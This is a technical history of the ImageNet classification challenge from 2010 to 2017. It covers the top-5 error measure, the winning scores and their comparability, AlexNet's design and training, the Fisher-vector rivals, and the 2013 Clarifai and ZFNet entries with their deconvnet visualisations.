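# The ILSVRC top-5 error curve, 2012 to 2017

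## The contest, its error measure and the winning scores

The ImageNet Large Scale Visual Recognition Challenge (ILSVRC) was a yearly computer vision contest held from 2010 to 2017. Its best-known task was to write a program that could name the object in a photograph. Teams from universities and companies trained their systems on a shared set of labelled photographs, then submitted the systems' answers for new photographs whose labels the organisers kept hidden. The winning system got 28.2 percent of the test images wrong in 2010 and 2.3 percent wrong in 2017. Between those years, the field replaced hand-designed image features with neural networks that learn their own.

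The training photographs came from ImageNet, a database that sorts pictures by noun. It takes its categories from WordNet, a lexical database in which each entry is a set of synonyms for one concept and sits below broader concepts, as "whippet" sits below "dog". By August 2014 ImageNet held about 14.2 million images under 21,841 of these entries. Russakovsky, Deng and colleagues (2014) describe how they selected from these for the contest in *ImageNet Large Scale Visual Recognition Challenge*, the organisers' account of the first five contests. They chose 1,000 categories, none of which contains another, and supplied about 1.2 million training images. Teams could tune their systems on a validation set of a further 50,000 images with published labels. The test set, with hidden labels, had 150,000 images in 2010 and 100,000 in every later year.

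Some of the 1,000 categories are easy for anyone to recognize, such as "red fox" and "stingray", but others require specialist knowledge, such as the 120 dog breeds included from 2012 on.

The organisers found candidate photographs through Flickr and other image search engines, then paid workers on Amazon Mechanical Turk, an online marketplace for small tasks, to vote on whether each picture showed the category. When the organisers checked 1,500 test images by hand, they found five wrong labels, or about 0.3 percent. That hardly matters when the error is 28 percent, but it is more than a tenth of an error of 2.3 percent. Because the estimate rests on only five cases, the true rate of wrong labels could easily be half or double.

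### Five guesses and one label

Each image has exactly one label, because paying people to mark every object in more than a million photographs would have cost too much. Russakovsky and colleagues give the example of a photograph that shows a strawberry and an apple but is labelled only "strawberry". A system that answered "apple" would be marked wrong despite naming an object in the photograph. To avoid this, the organisers allowed more than one answer. Under the rules that ImageNet (2012) published for that year's contest, a system returned up to five categories per image, in descending order of confidence, and the image counted as correct if any of them matched the label.

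Written out, the top-5 error over N test images is

error = (1/N) × Σᵢ minⱼ d(cᵢⱼ, Cᵢ)

where Cᵢ is the label of image i, cᵢⱼ is the system's j-th guess for it (j runs from 1 to 5), and d is 0 if the two are the same and 1 if they differ. Suppose that for the strawberry photograph a system guesses apple, bowl, strawberry, lemon and fig. The five values of d are 1, 1, 0, 1 and 1. The smallest is 0, so the image adds nothing to the error. Put "pomegranate" in place of "strawberry" and all five values are 1, the smallest is 1, and the image counts as a miss. Top-1 error looks at the first guess alone, so on that measure both answers fail.

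Allowing five guesses also makes the measure lenient, because a system that cannot tell two similar terriers apart can name both without penalty. Random guessing still does badly, since five random picks from 1,000 equally common categories miss 99.5 percent of the time.

In 2010 and 2011 the organisers also computed a hierarchical error, which penalised confusing one dog breed with another less than confusing a dog with a ship. They dropped it in 2012 because, according to Russakovsky and colleagues, top-5, top-1 and hierarchical error all ranked the entries in the same order. The order is nearly the same on ImageNet's 2010 results page, where the winner does not change but teams from Tokyo and Irvine swap third and fourth place depending on the measure.

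### From hand-made features to networks

The first two winners used no neural networks. In 2010 a team from NEC Labs America, the University of Illinois and Rutgers started from two hand-designed descriptions of small image patches. One, called SIFT, records the directions in which brightness changes. The other, LBP, records whether pixels are lighter or darker than their neighbours. Two coding methods turned these descriptions into long lists of numbers, and support vector machines, standard classifiers that find the boundary with the widest margin between categories, used them to sort the images. Using both coding methods instead of one cut the team's error from 34.6 percent, which would have placed second, to 28.8 percent. Tuning for the five-guess measure cut it further to 28.2 percent.

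The runner-up that year, Xerox Research Centre Europe (XRCE), had a top-5 error of 33.6 percent. It won in 2011 with 25.8 percent. Its method, which ImageNet (2011) lists under the title *Compressed Fisher vectors for Large Scale Visual Recognition*, describes an image by how its patches differ from a statistical model of patches in general. The resulting vectors are very long, so the team split each one into short pieces and replaced every piece with the nearest entry in a small codebook. It then trained one linear classifier per category on the compressed vectors.

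Every winner from 2012 on used convolutional networks. A convolutional network slides small filters, each a little grid of numbers, across the whole image and records how strongly each filter responds at each spot. The next layer does the same to those responses, and so on, until the last layer gives a score to each of the 1,000 categories. The numbers in the filters start out random, and during training an algorithm adjusts them after each batch of images so that the right category scores higher. Teams had two ways to reduce the error at test time. An ensemble is a group of separately trained networks whose predictions the team averages. Multi-crop testing runs a network on several cut-outs of the same image, typically the four corners and the centre plus their mirror images, and averages the predictions. ImageNet's 2014 results page lists Microsoft's research team at 9.1 percent error with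 a single network and 8.2 percent with several. The winning scores therefore come from collections of networks, and a single network run once would have had a higher error.

### The eight winning scores

For each year, the table gives the best entry trained only on the contest's images (provided-data entries). The last column shows the best entry trained with additional images (outside-data entries) if it did better.

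| Contest | Results announced | Winning team | Top-5 error, provided data (%) | Better score with outside data (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2010 | 2010 | NEC-UIUC (NEC Labs, Illinois, Rutgers) | 28.2 | none |
| 2011 | 26 October 2011 | XRCE (Xerox) | 25.8 | none |
| 2012 | 13 October 2012 | SuperVision (University of Toronto; the network is AlexNet) | 16.4 | 15.3 |
| 2013 | 14 November 2013 | Clarifai (a company) | 11.7 | 11.2 |
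| 2014 | by 2 September 2014 | GoogLeNet (Google) | 6.7 | none |
| 2015 | 10 December 2015 | MSRA (Microsoft Research; ResNet) | 3.57 | none |
| 2016 | 26 September 2016 | Trimps-Soushen (a research institute of China's Ministry of Public Security) | 2.99 | none |
| 2017 | 17 July 2017 | WMW (Momenta and Oxford; SENet) | 2.25 | none |

The organisers' slides for the final workshop, *Large Scale Visual Recognition Challenge (ILSVRC) 2017* (Park, Liu and colleagues, 2017), plot the same eight winners' scores, rounded. So the provided-data series of 28.2, 25.8, 16.4, 11.7, 6.7, 3.6, 3.0 and 2.3 is the organisers' own.

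Many popular accounts start the neural-network era at 15.3 percent instead, which is the score of a separate 2012 entry that the Toronto team trained on extra pictures from a larger ImageNet release. ImageNet's *Results of ILSVRC2013* (2013) lists a similar entry from Clarifai, which scored 11.2 percent with its usual networks plus one trained on 5,000 categories. A series that runs 15.3, 11.7, 6.7 includes extra training data only in its first point. It therefore overstates the fall from 2011 to 2012 as 10.5 points rather than 9.4, and understates the next fall as 3.6 points rather than 4.7.

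It is easy to confuse results from entries that used outside data with results from those that used only the provided data. Russakovsky and colleagues say they compare only provided-data entries, but their 2012 figure for the separate task of drawing a box around the object comes from Toronto's outside-data entry.

From 2014, entries that used outside training data had a separate track from those that used only the provided data, and outside data never again produced a better winning score. The best outside-data entry had an error of 11.4 percent in 2014 and, according to ImageNet's results page, 4.35 percent in 2015. For 2016, ImageNet lists Trimps-Soushen with the same winning score, 2.991 percent, on both tracks. In 2017 the best outside-data score was 2.71 percent. The strongest teams mostly entered the provided-data track, so the outside-data scores reflect which teams entered as much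 as the value of the extra data, and they are weak evidence that more images had stopped helping.

ImageNet (2015) also moved the boundary between the tracks by widening "provided data" to include images from any of that year's tasks, among them a new scene-recognition task with 8.1 million training photographs. The same rules abolished the stand-alone classification task. Teams now had to submit a box with each guess, although they could give the whole image as the box. The organisers still published the classification error separately, and the table uses that figure.

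The contests were not evenly spaced. ImageNet (2013) posted its results in mid-November, and the 2014 results were out less than ten months later, since the organisers' paper analysing them appeared on 2 September 2014. The 2015 results came more than fifteen months later. ImageNet (2016) then announced winners after nine and a half months, and ImageNet (2017) after a little under ten. Calculating how fast the error fell therefore requires dividing by the elapsed time rather than the number of contests.

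### How far the years are comparable

Error rates from the eight contests are comparable only if the test stayed about equally hard. This needs checking for the early years, because the categories changed twice. In 2011 the organisers replaced 321 of the 1,000 categories, removing ones like "New Zealand beach" that nobody could draw a box around. In 2012 they replaced another 90 with dog breeds. Of the original 1,000 categories, 639 were in all of the first five contests.

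Russakovsky and colleagues still call the results comparable because the scale of the data stayed the same. That argument is weak on its own, since two tests of the same size can differ in difficulty, and ninety extra dog breeds seem to make the test harder.

Better evidence comes from systems tested on more than one version of the contest. *ImageNet Classification with Deep Convolutional Neural Networks* reports that Krizhevsky, Sutskever and Hinton's network had a top-5 error of 17.0 percent on the 2010 test data. The 2010 winner had scored 28.2 percent on the same data, so a change of categories cannot explain that 11-point gap. In the 2012 contest the same team needed an ensemble to reach 16.4 percent, which suggests that the newer test was slightly harder, if anything. Among teams using older methods, XRCE's error rose from 25.8 percent in 2011 to 27.1 in 2012, while a University of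 Amsterdam team's fell from 31.0 to 29.6. Both teams had changed their systems in the meantime, so neither comparison isolates the effect of the new categories. Still, the new categories seem to have changed the error by a point or two in either direction, while the winning error fell by more than nine points.

After 2012 the difficulty disappears. The categories, the training images and the test images for classification all stayed as they were, and ImageNet treats the years 2012 to 2017 as a single dataset with a single test set. (The organisers updated that test set in October 2019, so scores from after that date may not line up exactly with the table.)

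All six contests used the same test set of 100,000 photographs. Each time a team sees a score, it learns a little about which changes happen to suit those photographs, so over many tries a system can get better at the test without getting better at recognising objects. The organisers also ran a server that scored entries outside the contest, and they eventually adopted a policy of no more than two submissions a week.

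### The sampling error

Even an honest score has some luck in it, since a different draw of 100,000 photographs would have given a slightly different number. The size of this effect is easy to work out. Treat each test image as an independent trial that the system gets wrong with probability p. The standard error of the measured rate over n images is then

√( p(1 − p) / n )

For the 2015 winner, the error rate p is 0.0357 and the number of test images n is 100,000, so the standard error, √(p(1 − p)/n), is about 0.00059, or 0.06 percentage points. The measured score should fall within two standard errors of the true one roughly 95 percent of the time, so the true error is probably between 3.45 and 3.69 percent.

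Russakovsky and colleagues estimated the same quantity with the bootstrap instead of a formula. They drew thousands of random samples from the test images, with replacement, rescored each entry on every sample, and looked at the spread of the scores. For GoogLeNet's 6.66 percent error, they report a 99.9 percent interval of 6.40 to 6.92. The formula gives a standard error of 0.079 points, and extending 3.29 standard errors on either side for 99.9 percent gives the same interval to two decimals.

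By this standard, every step in the table from 2012 on is real, since even the smallest, from 3.57 to 2.99 percent, is about ten standard errors. Differences within a year can be too small to distinguish from chance. In 2015 an entry called ReCeption scored 3.581 percent against MSRA's 3.567, a gap of 14 images in 100,000. Because both systems classified the same photographs, the significance of that gap depends on how many images only one of them got right. The gap would reach two standard errors only if there were no more than about 50 such images. Two separately built systems that each miss about 3,570 images would almost certainly disagree on far more than that, so the 2015 classification contest was in effect a tie.

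## 2012: AlexNet and the fall from 26 to 16 percent

The winning error fell by 9.4 percentage points between the 2011 and 2012 contests, the largest absolute drop in the series. The 2012 winners were Alex Krizhevsky, Ilya Sutskever and Geoffrey Hinton of the University of Toronto, who entered as SuperVision with the network now called AlexNet. They were the only team to use a neural network that year. The ImageNet (2012) results page lists five other teams in the classification task, and all five built on Fisher vectors, the hand-designed method that had won in 2011.

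### The Fisher-vector systems

A Fisher-vector system first takes thousands of small patches from a photograph and computes a short list of numbers for each using a fixed procedure. Sánchez and Perronnin took about 10,000 patches per image in *High-Dimensional Signature Compression for Large-Scale Image Classification*. They described each patch with SIFT, the record of brightness changes that the 2010 winners also used, and compressed the description to 64 numbers.

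The system then has to combine these 10,000 short lists into one long list whose length is the same for every image. An older method, the bag of visual words, keeps a vocabulary of typical patches and counts how many of the image's patches come closest to each. Fisher vectors record more than counts. The designers first fit a mixture of bell-shaped (Gaussian) distributions to patches from many photographs, without using the category labels. For a new photograph, the system measures how the patches deviate from this mixture. Sánchez, Perronnin and colleagues (2013), in *Image Classification with the Fisher Vector*, give the two main components for Gaussian k:

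mean part = 1/(T√wₖ) × Σₜ γₜ(k) (xₜ − μₖ)/σₖ

spread part = 1/(T√(2wₖ)) × Σₜ γₜ(k) [ (xₜ − μₖ)²/σₖ² − 1 ]

Here xₜ is the description of patch t, T is the number of patches, and γₜ(k) is the probability that patch t belongs to Gaussian k, which has weight wₖ, mean μₖ and standard deviation σₖ. The mean part shows whether the patches near a Gaussian lie to one side of its centre, and the spread part shows whether they scatter more widely than the mixture predicts. If the patches look like those of photographs in general, both parts are near zero, so ordinary background contributes little.

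Sánchez and Perronnin used 1,024 Gaussians and computed four vectors per image, one for the whole image and one each for its top, middle and bottom thirds. Together these contained 2 × 64 × 1,024 × 4 = 524,288 numbers. At this length, the vectors for the 2010 contest's images would fill about 2.8 terabytes, so the team compressed them. Such long vectors were useful because the contest had so many categories. When the team lengthened the vectors from 2,048 to 32,768 numbers in a smaller experiment, top-5 accuracy rose only from 97.5 to 98.2 percent with ten categories, but from 32.7 to 46.2 percent with 1,000.

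Finally, a linear classifier for each category multiplies every number in the vector by a weight and adds up the results. The five categories with the highest totals are the system's guesses. With SIFT alone, the full-length system had an error of 32.1 percent on the 2010 test. Averaging its scores with those of a second system, which described the colours of the patches instead, reduced the error to 25.7 percent. Each system took about three and a half days to train on a machine with 16 processors.

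Only the linear classifiers learn from the labels, so if SIFT omits the detail that distinguishes a weasel from an otter, training on more labelled photographs cannot recover it.

### AlexNet layer by layer

AlexNet takes the colour values of a 224 × 224 pixel image and passes them through eight layers of adjustable weights. The first five layers are convolutional and the last three are fully connected, meaning every unit receives every output of the previous layer. The table gives the layer dimensions from Krizhevsky and colleagues, and the number of weights calculated from those dimensions.

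| Layer | Filters or units | Inputs to each | Weights |
|---|---|---|---|
| Convolutional 1 | 96 | 11 × 11 × 3 | 35,000 |
| Convolutional 2 | 256 | 5 × 5 × 48 | 307,000 |
| Convolutional 3 | 384 | 3 × 3 × 256 | 885,000 |
| Convolutional 4 | 384 | 3 × 3 × 192 | 664,000 |
| Convolutional 5 | 256 | 3 × 3 × 192 | 442,000 |
| Fully connected 1 | 4,096 | 9,216 | 37.7 million |
| Fully connected 2 | 4,096 | 4,096 | 16.8 million |
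| Fully connected 3 | 1,000 | 4,096 | 4.1 million |

The weights add up to about 61 million, in line with the 60 million the Toronto team reported. Only about 4 percent are in the convolutional layers, but removing any one of the middle ones raised the top-1 error by about 2 points.

Pooling steps follow the first, second and fifth convolutional layers. Each pooling unit keeps only the strongest response in a 3 × 3 neighbourhood, which shrinks the grid and makes the exact position of a feature matter less. A function called softmax then turns the last layer's category scores z into probabilities:

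p(c) = exp(z_c) / Σⱼ exp(zⱼ)

The five categories with the highest probabilities are the network's guesses.

Simonyan, Vedaldi and Zisserman, who had entered the 2012 contest with Fisher vectors, pointed out in *Deep Fisher Networks for Large-Scale Image Classification* that parts of convolutional networks resemble the older hand-crafted systems. Both kinds of system compute local features all over the image and then pool them. AlexNet does this through several layers and uses the labels to adjust all of them, including the filters applied to the raw pixels.

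Convolutional networks had existed since the 1980s, but training one this large on more than a million photographs required a good deal of engineering. Krizhevsky and colleagues thought the most important design choice was the rectified linear unit, which outputs

f(x) = max(0, x)

Older networks mostly used activation functions such as tanh, which flatten out for large inputs. There, changing a weight barely changes the output, so training is slow. On CIFAR-10, a set of small images, a four-layer network with rectified linear units reached 25 percent training error six times faster than the same network with tanh.

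The next problem was memory. The team trained on GPUs, graphics chips that do many simple calculations in parallel, and each of theirs had only 3 gigabytes. They therefore put half of the filters on each of two GPUs and let the GPUs exchange data only at certain layers, which is why each filter in the second layer receives 48 inputs per position instead of 96. The two-GPU network's top-5 error was 1.2 points lower than that of a one-GPU network with half as many filters in most convolutional layers. A normalisation step, which damps a filter's response where neighbouring filters respond strongly, lowered the error by another 1.2 points. Letting the pooling neighbourhoods overlap lowered it by 0.3 points.

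### Training without memorising

A network with 60 million weights, trained on 1.2 million photographs, can fit the training images closely and still do badly on new ones. Krizhevsky and colleagues used two main ways to reduce this problem.

One way AlexNet's designers reduced overfitting was to vary the training images. They shrank each photograph to 256 × 256 pixels and trained on random 224 × 224 cut-outs and their mirror images. This multiplied the training set by 2,048, although the copies were very similar to one another. They also shifted the colours of each image at random to imitate changes in lighting, which lowered the top-1 error by more than a percentage point. They wrote that without the random cut-outs they would have had to use much smaller networks.

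The other remedy was dropout, which Hinton's group had recently introduced. At each training step, dropout sets the output of each unit in the first two fully connected layers to zero with probability one half. A unit then can't depend on particular other units, so it learns features that are useful in many combinations. At test time the network uses all the units and halves their outputs to compensate. Dropout roughly doubled the number of training steps.

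The training itself was ordinary gradient descent, which updates each weight w in two steps:

v ← 0.9v − 0.0005εw − εg

w ← w + v

Here g is the slope of the training error with respect to the weight, averaged over a batch of 128 images, and ε sets the step size. The term 0.9v carries over most of the previous step, and the term with 0.0005 pulls the weights gently towards zero. The team started with ε at 0.01 and divided it by ten whenever the validation error stopped improving, three times in all. About 90 passes through the training set, or more than 800,000 updates, took five to six days on the two GPUs. One of Sánchez and Perronnin's systems had taken almost as long on ordinary processors, but the hardware is too different to infer much about the amount of computation from these times.

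The Toronto team's experiments show that the parts of AlexNet helped, but not how much of the whole gain came from each. Simply adding the gains from the three network changes with top-5 figures (the second GPU, the normalisation and the overlapping pooling) gives 2.7 points, a small part of the distance to the Fisher-vector systems. For dropout and the random cut-outs, the team reported severe overfitting without them but gave no error rates.

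### One network, five networks and seven

The Toronto team submitted averages of several networks to the contest. The paper's results table also has scores for single networks, which the team measured on the validation set because the test labels were secret. The team reported that validation and test errors never differed by more than 0.1 points.

| System | Training images | Top-5, validation (%) | Top-5, test (%) |
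|---|---|---|---|
| One network | contest only | 18.2 | not available |
| Five networks, averaged | contest only | 16.4 | 16.4 |
| One network, pretrained | contest and wider ImageNet | 16.6 | not available |
| Seven networks, averaged | two of the seven pretrained | 15.4 | 15.3 |

The pretrained networks first learned to classify ImageNet's entire autumn 2011 release, about 15 million images in 22,000 categories and then continued training on the contest's images. A single pretrained network had an error 1.6 points lower than one without pretraining, but it also had a sixth convolutional layer, so the extra images may not account for all of the improvement.

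Averaging the predictions of five networks lowered AlexNet's error from 18.2 to 16.4 percent. The runner-up scored 26.2 percent, so a single network would still have won by 8 points. The 18.2 percent figure also includes some averaging, because the network ran on ten crops of each image. On the 2010 test, running it once per image instead raised the error from 17.0 to 18.3 percent. If the effect was similar in 2012, a single network run once per image would have had an error of about 19.5 percent, still far below every other team's.

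### The rest of the 2012 field

The runner-up was ISI, a team from the University of Tokyo, with an error of 26.2 percent. Its entry was also an average, a weighted sum of four classifiers that used Fisher vectors with different patch descriptions. Oxford followed with 27.0 percent, XRCE (now working with the French institute INRIA) with 27.1 and Amsterdam with 29.6. A separate collaboration between INRIA and Xerox had an error of 34.5 percent with a simpler classifier, which assigns an image to the category with the nearest average vector.

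ISI's error fell from 36.0 percent in 2011 to 26.2 percent in 2012. That 9.8-point drop was slightly larger than the drop in the winning score, but it only brought the team level with the previous year's best. Russakovsky and colleagues give a 99.9 percent interval of 25.71 to 26.65 for ISI's 2012 score, which includes the 25.8 percent that won in 2011. Judging by the contest scores alone, the best hand-designed systems had made no progress in a year.

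A comparison by ImageNet found AlexNet ahead of ISI in nearly all of the 1,000 categories. AlexNet's largest margins were 52 percentage points for "weasel" and 39 for "Great Dane", while ISI's largest were 6 points, for categories such as "fountain" and "jigsaw puzzle". Both systems did poorly on ladles, with AlexNet recognising 31 percent of them and ISI 11 percent.

### Was the 2012 test harder?

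XRCE's error rose from 25.8 percent in 2011 to 27.1 percent in 2012, which is odd because the team told the organisers that better training had improved its validation results by about 2 percent. Chance cannot explain the rise, since the 99.9 percent interval for the 2012 score runs from 26.60 to 27.52 percent and a similar interval around the 2011 score would lie entirely below it.

The obvious explanation is a harder test, and XRCE's remark allows a rough estimate of how much harder. If "2 percent" means 2 percentage points, the old training method would have scored about 29 percent in 2012, about 3 points worse than in 2011. If it means 2 percent of the error, the old method would have been just under 2 points worse. Amsterdam reported an error about 8 percent lower than its 2011 system's on validation data. If that is a proportion, the old system would have scored about 32 percent on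 the 2012 test, compared with 31.0 in 2011. If it means percentage points, the difference is much bigger. These estimates assume that both teams measured their gains on the 2012 validation set, which their short descriptions don't make clear.

A similar picture emerges from systems of the same type on the 2010 and 2012 data.

| System | 2010 test (%) | 2012 contest (%) | Difference (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
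| AlexNet, one network | 17.0 | 18.2 (validation) | 1.2 |
| Fisher vectors, about 1 million numbers per image | 25.7 | 27.1 | 1.4 |
| Fisher vectors, about 65,000 numbers per image | 28.0 | 33.4 | 5.4 |

AlexNet provides the cleanest comparison because its design was the same both times. The 2010 Fisher-vector figures come from work by Sánchez and Perronnin and by Sánchez and colleagues, and the 2012 figures come from XRCE's two contest entries. Their settings may have differed in ways that the contest descriptions omit, and the 5.4-point difference looks suspiciously large next to the other two. But all three differences are in the same direction, so the 2012 contest was probably harder by at least a point.

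The 90 dog breeds that the organisers added in 2012 are the most obvious possible explanation for the rise in error. They made up 9 percent of the test images. XRCE's overall error rose by 1.3 points, and for the breeds to account for that, their error would have to be about 14 points higher than that of the categories they replaced. That is easy to believe for Fisher vectors, which describe texture well but had to distinguish between similar breeds, such as different terriers. A rise of 3 points would require a difference of 33 points, which is harder to believe because a system may name five breeds for each picture.

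The organisers' figures on individual categories only weakly support the dogs as an explanation. *Large Scale Visual Recognition Challenge 2012* (Deng, Berg and colleagues, 2012) lists the ten categories with the highest average error across all submissions. All ten are man-made objects, and the worst were "ladle" at 88 percent, "hatchet" at 86 and "spatula" at 83. AlexNet recognised every test photograph of one dog breed, the Leonberg.

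Other breeds were very hard. The 2012 contest had a side task that gave systems a box around each dog and asked them to name the breed, and only teams with hand-designed features entered it. On a scale from 0 to 1, their average precision was 0.79 for the Leonberg, 0.07 for the Great Dane and 0.03 for the soft-coated wheaten terrier. Because the breeds include some of the easiest categories and some very hard ones, lists of extremes cannot show how hard the 90 new breeds were on average. The dogs could account for a rise of a point or so. But Deng and colleagues also note that the organisers collected new validation and test photographs each year, and those may have been harder for reasons unrelated to dogs.

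### Both methods on the 2010 test

The 2010 test avoids these difficulties, because researchers ran both kinds of system on the same 150,000 photographs.

| System | Top-1 error (%) | Top-5 error (%) |
|---|---|---|
| 2010 winner, six models averaged | 47.1 | 28.2 |
| Fisher vectors, two classifiers averaged | 45.7 | 25.7 |
| AlexNet, one network | 37.5 | 17.0 |

Sánchez and Perronnin's 25.7 percent was the best published result before AlexNet, according to Krizhevsky and colleagues. AlexNet reduced the error by 8.7 points, or 34 percent. The previous improvement on the same test, from 28.2 to 25.7 percent, was 2.5 points. AlexNet's was about three and a half times as large, and it did not result from a change in the test. Whether it counts as a discontinuity depends on how one measures the earlier trend.

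If anything, 8.7 points is a low estimate, since it compares a single network with an average of two classifiers. In 2012, averaging five networks cut the error by a tenth. The same cut on the 2010 test would bring AlexNet's error to a little over 15 percent and the gain to about 10 points, or 40 percent of the earlier error. The 9.4-point fall in the contest series lies between these two figures, so it is a fair measure of the jump, even though it compares results from different tests. The Toronto team later said its network "almost halved" the error rate, which is generous. Going from ISI's 26.2 percent to 15.3 is a 42 percent reduction, and it relies on extra training images. With the contest's images alone, the reduction is 37 percent.

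Krizhevsky and colleagues ran most of their experiments on the 2010 version of the contest, whose test labels were public, so they could have unintentionally tuned the network to the test. This is unlikely to explain the gain, because the 2012 test labels were secret and the five-network entry had a top-5 error of 16.4 percent on both the validation and test images.

A better objection concerns the training data. Sánchez and colleagues noted that the Toronto team, unlike them, had enlarged its training set with random crops and lighting changes. Some of the 8.7 points may therefore come from the altered images rather than the network. Measuring how many would require training a Fisher-vector system on the same images. Still, the Toronto team's one figure for colour shifting is a reduction of a little over one point in top-1 error, compared with a top-1 gap of 8.2 points.

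AlexNet's advantage also held on a much larger version of ImageNet, with 10,184 categories and 8.9 million images. A variant with one more convolutional layer had a top-1 error of 67.4 percent, compared with 78.1 percent for the best earlier method. This comparison somewhat overstates the network's advantage. Sánchez and colleagues learned from Krizhevsky that the Toronto team had averaged over images, whereas the usual practice was to average over categories. Averaging over images gives more weight to the large categories, which tend to be easier because they have the most training examples.

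## 2013: Clarifai's win and the ZFNet design

The winning error fell from 16.4 percent in 2012 to 11.7 percent in 2013, a relative reduction of 29 percent. The winner was Clarifai, a new company founded by Matthew Zeiler. Many lecture courses instead name ZFNet as the winner. That name comes from ZF, a separate entry by Zeiler and Rob Fergus of New York University, which finished third with 13.5 percent. A team from the National University of Singapore (NUS) came second with 13.0 percent.

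### How Clarifai became ZFNet

The two entries had a common origin. In Crayon Data's *Interview with Clarifai founder Matthew Zeiler*, Zeiler says he started the company straight after a PhD that Fergus supervised. According to the team descriptions on ImageNet's results page, Zeiler was Clarifai's only member, and both teams chose their architectures with the help of the same technique, which produces images of what each layer of a network responds to.

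Zeiler and Fergus (2013) described this tool in *Visualizing and Understanding Convolutional Networks*, in the same month as the contest. The ImageNet (2013) workshop programme for 7 December lists a talk by Zeiler, under almost the same title, as the first by an entrant in the classification session. The paper was therefore the natural one to cite for the winning system.

*Visualizing and Understanding Convolutional Networks* does not describe the winning system. According to a footnote in the 2013 version, results in the contest had already surpassed the paper's best. The 2014 version lists Clarifai separately, citing only the results page, and calls its own model "some way short of the winner".

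| System | Networks averaged | Top-5 error, test (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Paper, best single network | 1 | 16.1 |
| Paper, best ensemble | 6 | 14.8 |
| ZF, contest entry | 5 | 13.5 |
| Clarifai, single network | 1 | 12.5 |
| Clarifai, provided data | several | 11.7 |
| Clarifai, outside data | several | 11.2 |

The label "ZFNet, 11.2 percent" combines the name of the third-placed team's network with the score that Clarifai, the winner, achieved using outside data. That score is listed first on the results page.

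Teaching material spread the mistake. A copy of Stanford's course notes at the University of Maryland, Baltimore County, identifies the 2013 winner as a network by Zeiler and Fergus that "became known as the ZFNet". Li, Johnson and Yeung (2018), in *CNN Architectures*, attribute Clarifai's 11.7 percent to ZFNet. The University of Illinois' *Convolutional architectures* slides list "Clarifai or ZFNet" as one winner, and a chart used by Maji (2026), in *CNN Architectures*, still shows "Zeiler & Fergus" for 2013. *A Survey of the Recent Architectures of Deep Convolutional Neural Networks* (2019) applies the name ZfNet to the visualisation tool, which is not a classifier.

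On the Stanford slide, Li and colleagues describe a version of AlexNet with a changed first layer and with 512, 1,024 and 512 filters in the last three convolutional layers. This is the best single network in the ZFNet paper, with an error of 16.1 percent. It cannot be Clarifai's network, for which Clarifai reported 65 million weights. The network on the slide had about 108 million if its fully connected layers kept their usual 4,096 units.

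### From a layer's activity back to pixels

Zeiler and Fergus complained that without knowing why convolutional networks worked, researchers could improve them only by trial and error. First-layer filters are easy to inspect because they apply directly to pixels and look like small pictures. Later filters apply to the outputs of earlier layers, so displaying their weights reveals little.

The paper's tool is a deconvolutional network, or deconvnet, which runs the operations of a trained network in reverse. It learns nothing itself. The procedure is:

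1. Run a photograph through the trained network. At each pooling step, record where the strongest response in each neighbourhood was. These records are called switches.
2. Choose one response in the layer of interest and set all the others in that layer to zero.
3. Undo the pooling by putting each value back at the position its switch recorded, with zeros around it.
4. Set any negative values to zero.
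5. Apply the layer's own filters, flipped vertically and horizontally, which spreads each value over the patch it came from.
6. Repeat steps 3 to 5 for each layer below, down to the pixels.

Suppose four neighbouring responses are 1, 7, 3 and 2. Pooling passes on the 7, and the switch records the second position. During unpooling, the reconstructed value goes into the second position and the other three get zeros.

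The result is close to the gradient of the chosen response, meaning how much it would change if each pixel changed slightly. The main difference is in step 4. If R is the signal coming down and x is the value that entered the rectifier on the way up, the two rules are

gradient: R if x > 0, otherwise 0

deconvnet: max(0, R)

Zeiler and Fergus also tried the gradient's rule at this step and found the pictures much less clear.

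For each filter, they displayed the nine strongest responses across the validation images. Second-layer filters responded to corners and combinations of edges and colours, and third-layer filters to textures such as mesh. Some fourth-layer filters responded to dog faces or birds' legs, and the fifth layer responded to whole objects in varying poses. One fifth-layer filter responded strongly to photographs that seemed to have nothing in common, and the deconvnet showed that it was responding to the grass in the background.

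These pictures need some caution, partly because the switches come from a particular photograph and build some of its layout into the reconstruction. *Striving for Simplicity* (2014) reports that the method failed to produce sharp, recognisable structure for the higher layers of a network without max-pooling, which suggests that the switches provide much of the sharpness. *What Do We Understand About Convolutional Networks?* (2018) objects that interpreting such pictures is subjective, since the method's inventors usually do it by eye.

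Zeiler and Fergus partly checked the deconvnet's results by sliding a grey square across a photograph and measuring how the network's responses changed. When the square covered the part the deconvnet had highlighted for a filter, that filter's response dropped sharply. In a picture of a Pomeranian with a ball, covering the dog's face lowered the probability of "Pomeranian", and the network's top prediction became "tennis ball". The paper shows only three such photographs, so this is more an illustration than a systematic test. The method also shows one response at a time, whereas the network classifies using many together.

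### The changes to AlexNet's first layers

The visualisations showed two faults in AlexNet. The first-layer filters responded to very fine and very coarse patterns, with little in between. The second-layer pictures contained aliasing, false patterns that appear when a system samples fine detail too sparsely. Zeiler and Fergus blamed the aliasing on AlexNet's stride of 4, which moved the first-layer filters four pixels at a time.

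Zeiler and Fergus reduced AlexNet's first-layer filters from 11 × 11 to 7 × 7 pixels and the stride from 4 to 2. This cut the layer's weights from about 35,000 to about 14,000, but the layer sampled the image at four times as many positions. The second layer used a stride of 2 instead of 1, which brought the grid back to AlexNet's 13 × 13 by the third layer.

With these changes, the top-5 validation error of a single network fell to 16.5 percent, compared with 18.1 percent for Zeiler and Fergus's replication of AlexNet. The filters and strides may not account for all of the 1.6-point drop. The new network ran on one GPU, so Zeiler and Fergus also used full connections in the later convolutional layers, where AlexNet had needed restricted ones. They did not report results for either change alone.

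Zeiler and Fergus found that a few first-layer filters grew to dominate the others during training, and they fixed this by scaling down any filter whose weights became too large. Training ran for 70 passes through the images and took 12 days.

### Removing and widening layers

Zeiler and Fergus then removed or resized parts of both networks and retrained them from scratch. In the table, layers 6 and 7 are the two large fully connected layers.

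| Network | Top-1 error, training (%) | Top-1 error, validation (%) | Top-5 error, validation (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| AlexNet replication | 35.1 | 40.5 | 18.1 |
| Without layers 3 and 4 | 41.8 | 45.4 | 22.1 |
| Without layer 7 | 27.4 | 40.0 | 18.4 |
| Without layers 6 and 7 | 27.4 | 44.8 | 22.4 |
| Without layers 3, 4, 6 and 7 | 71.1 | 71.3 | 50.1 |
| New design | 33.1 | 38.4 | 16.5 |
| New design, 2,048 units in layers 6 and 7 | 38.2 | 40.2 | 17.6 |
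| New design, 8,192 units in layers 6 and 7 | 22.0 | 38.8 | 17.0 |
| New design, more filters in layers 3 to 5 | 18.8 | 37.5 | 16.0 |
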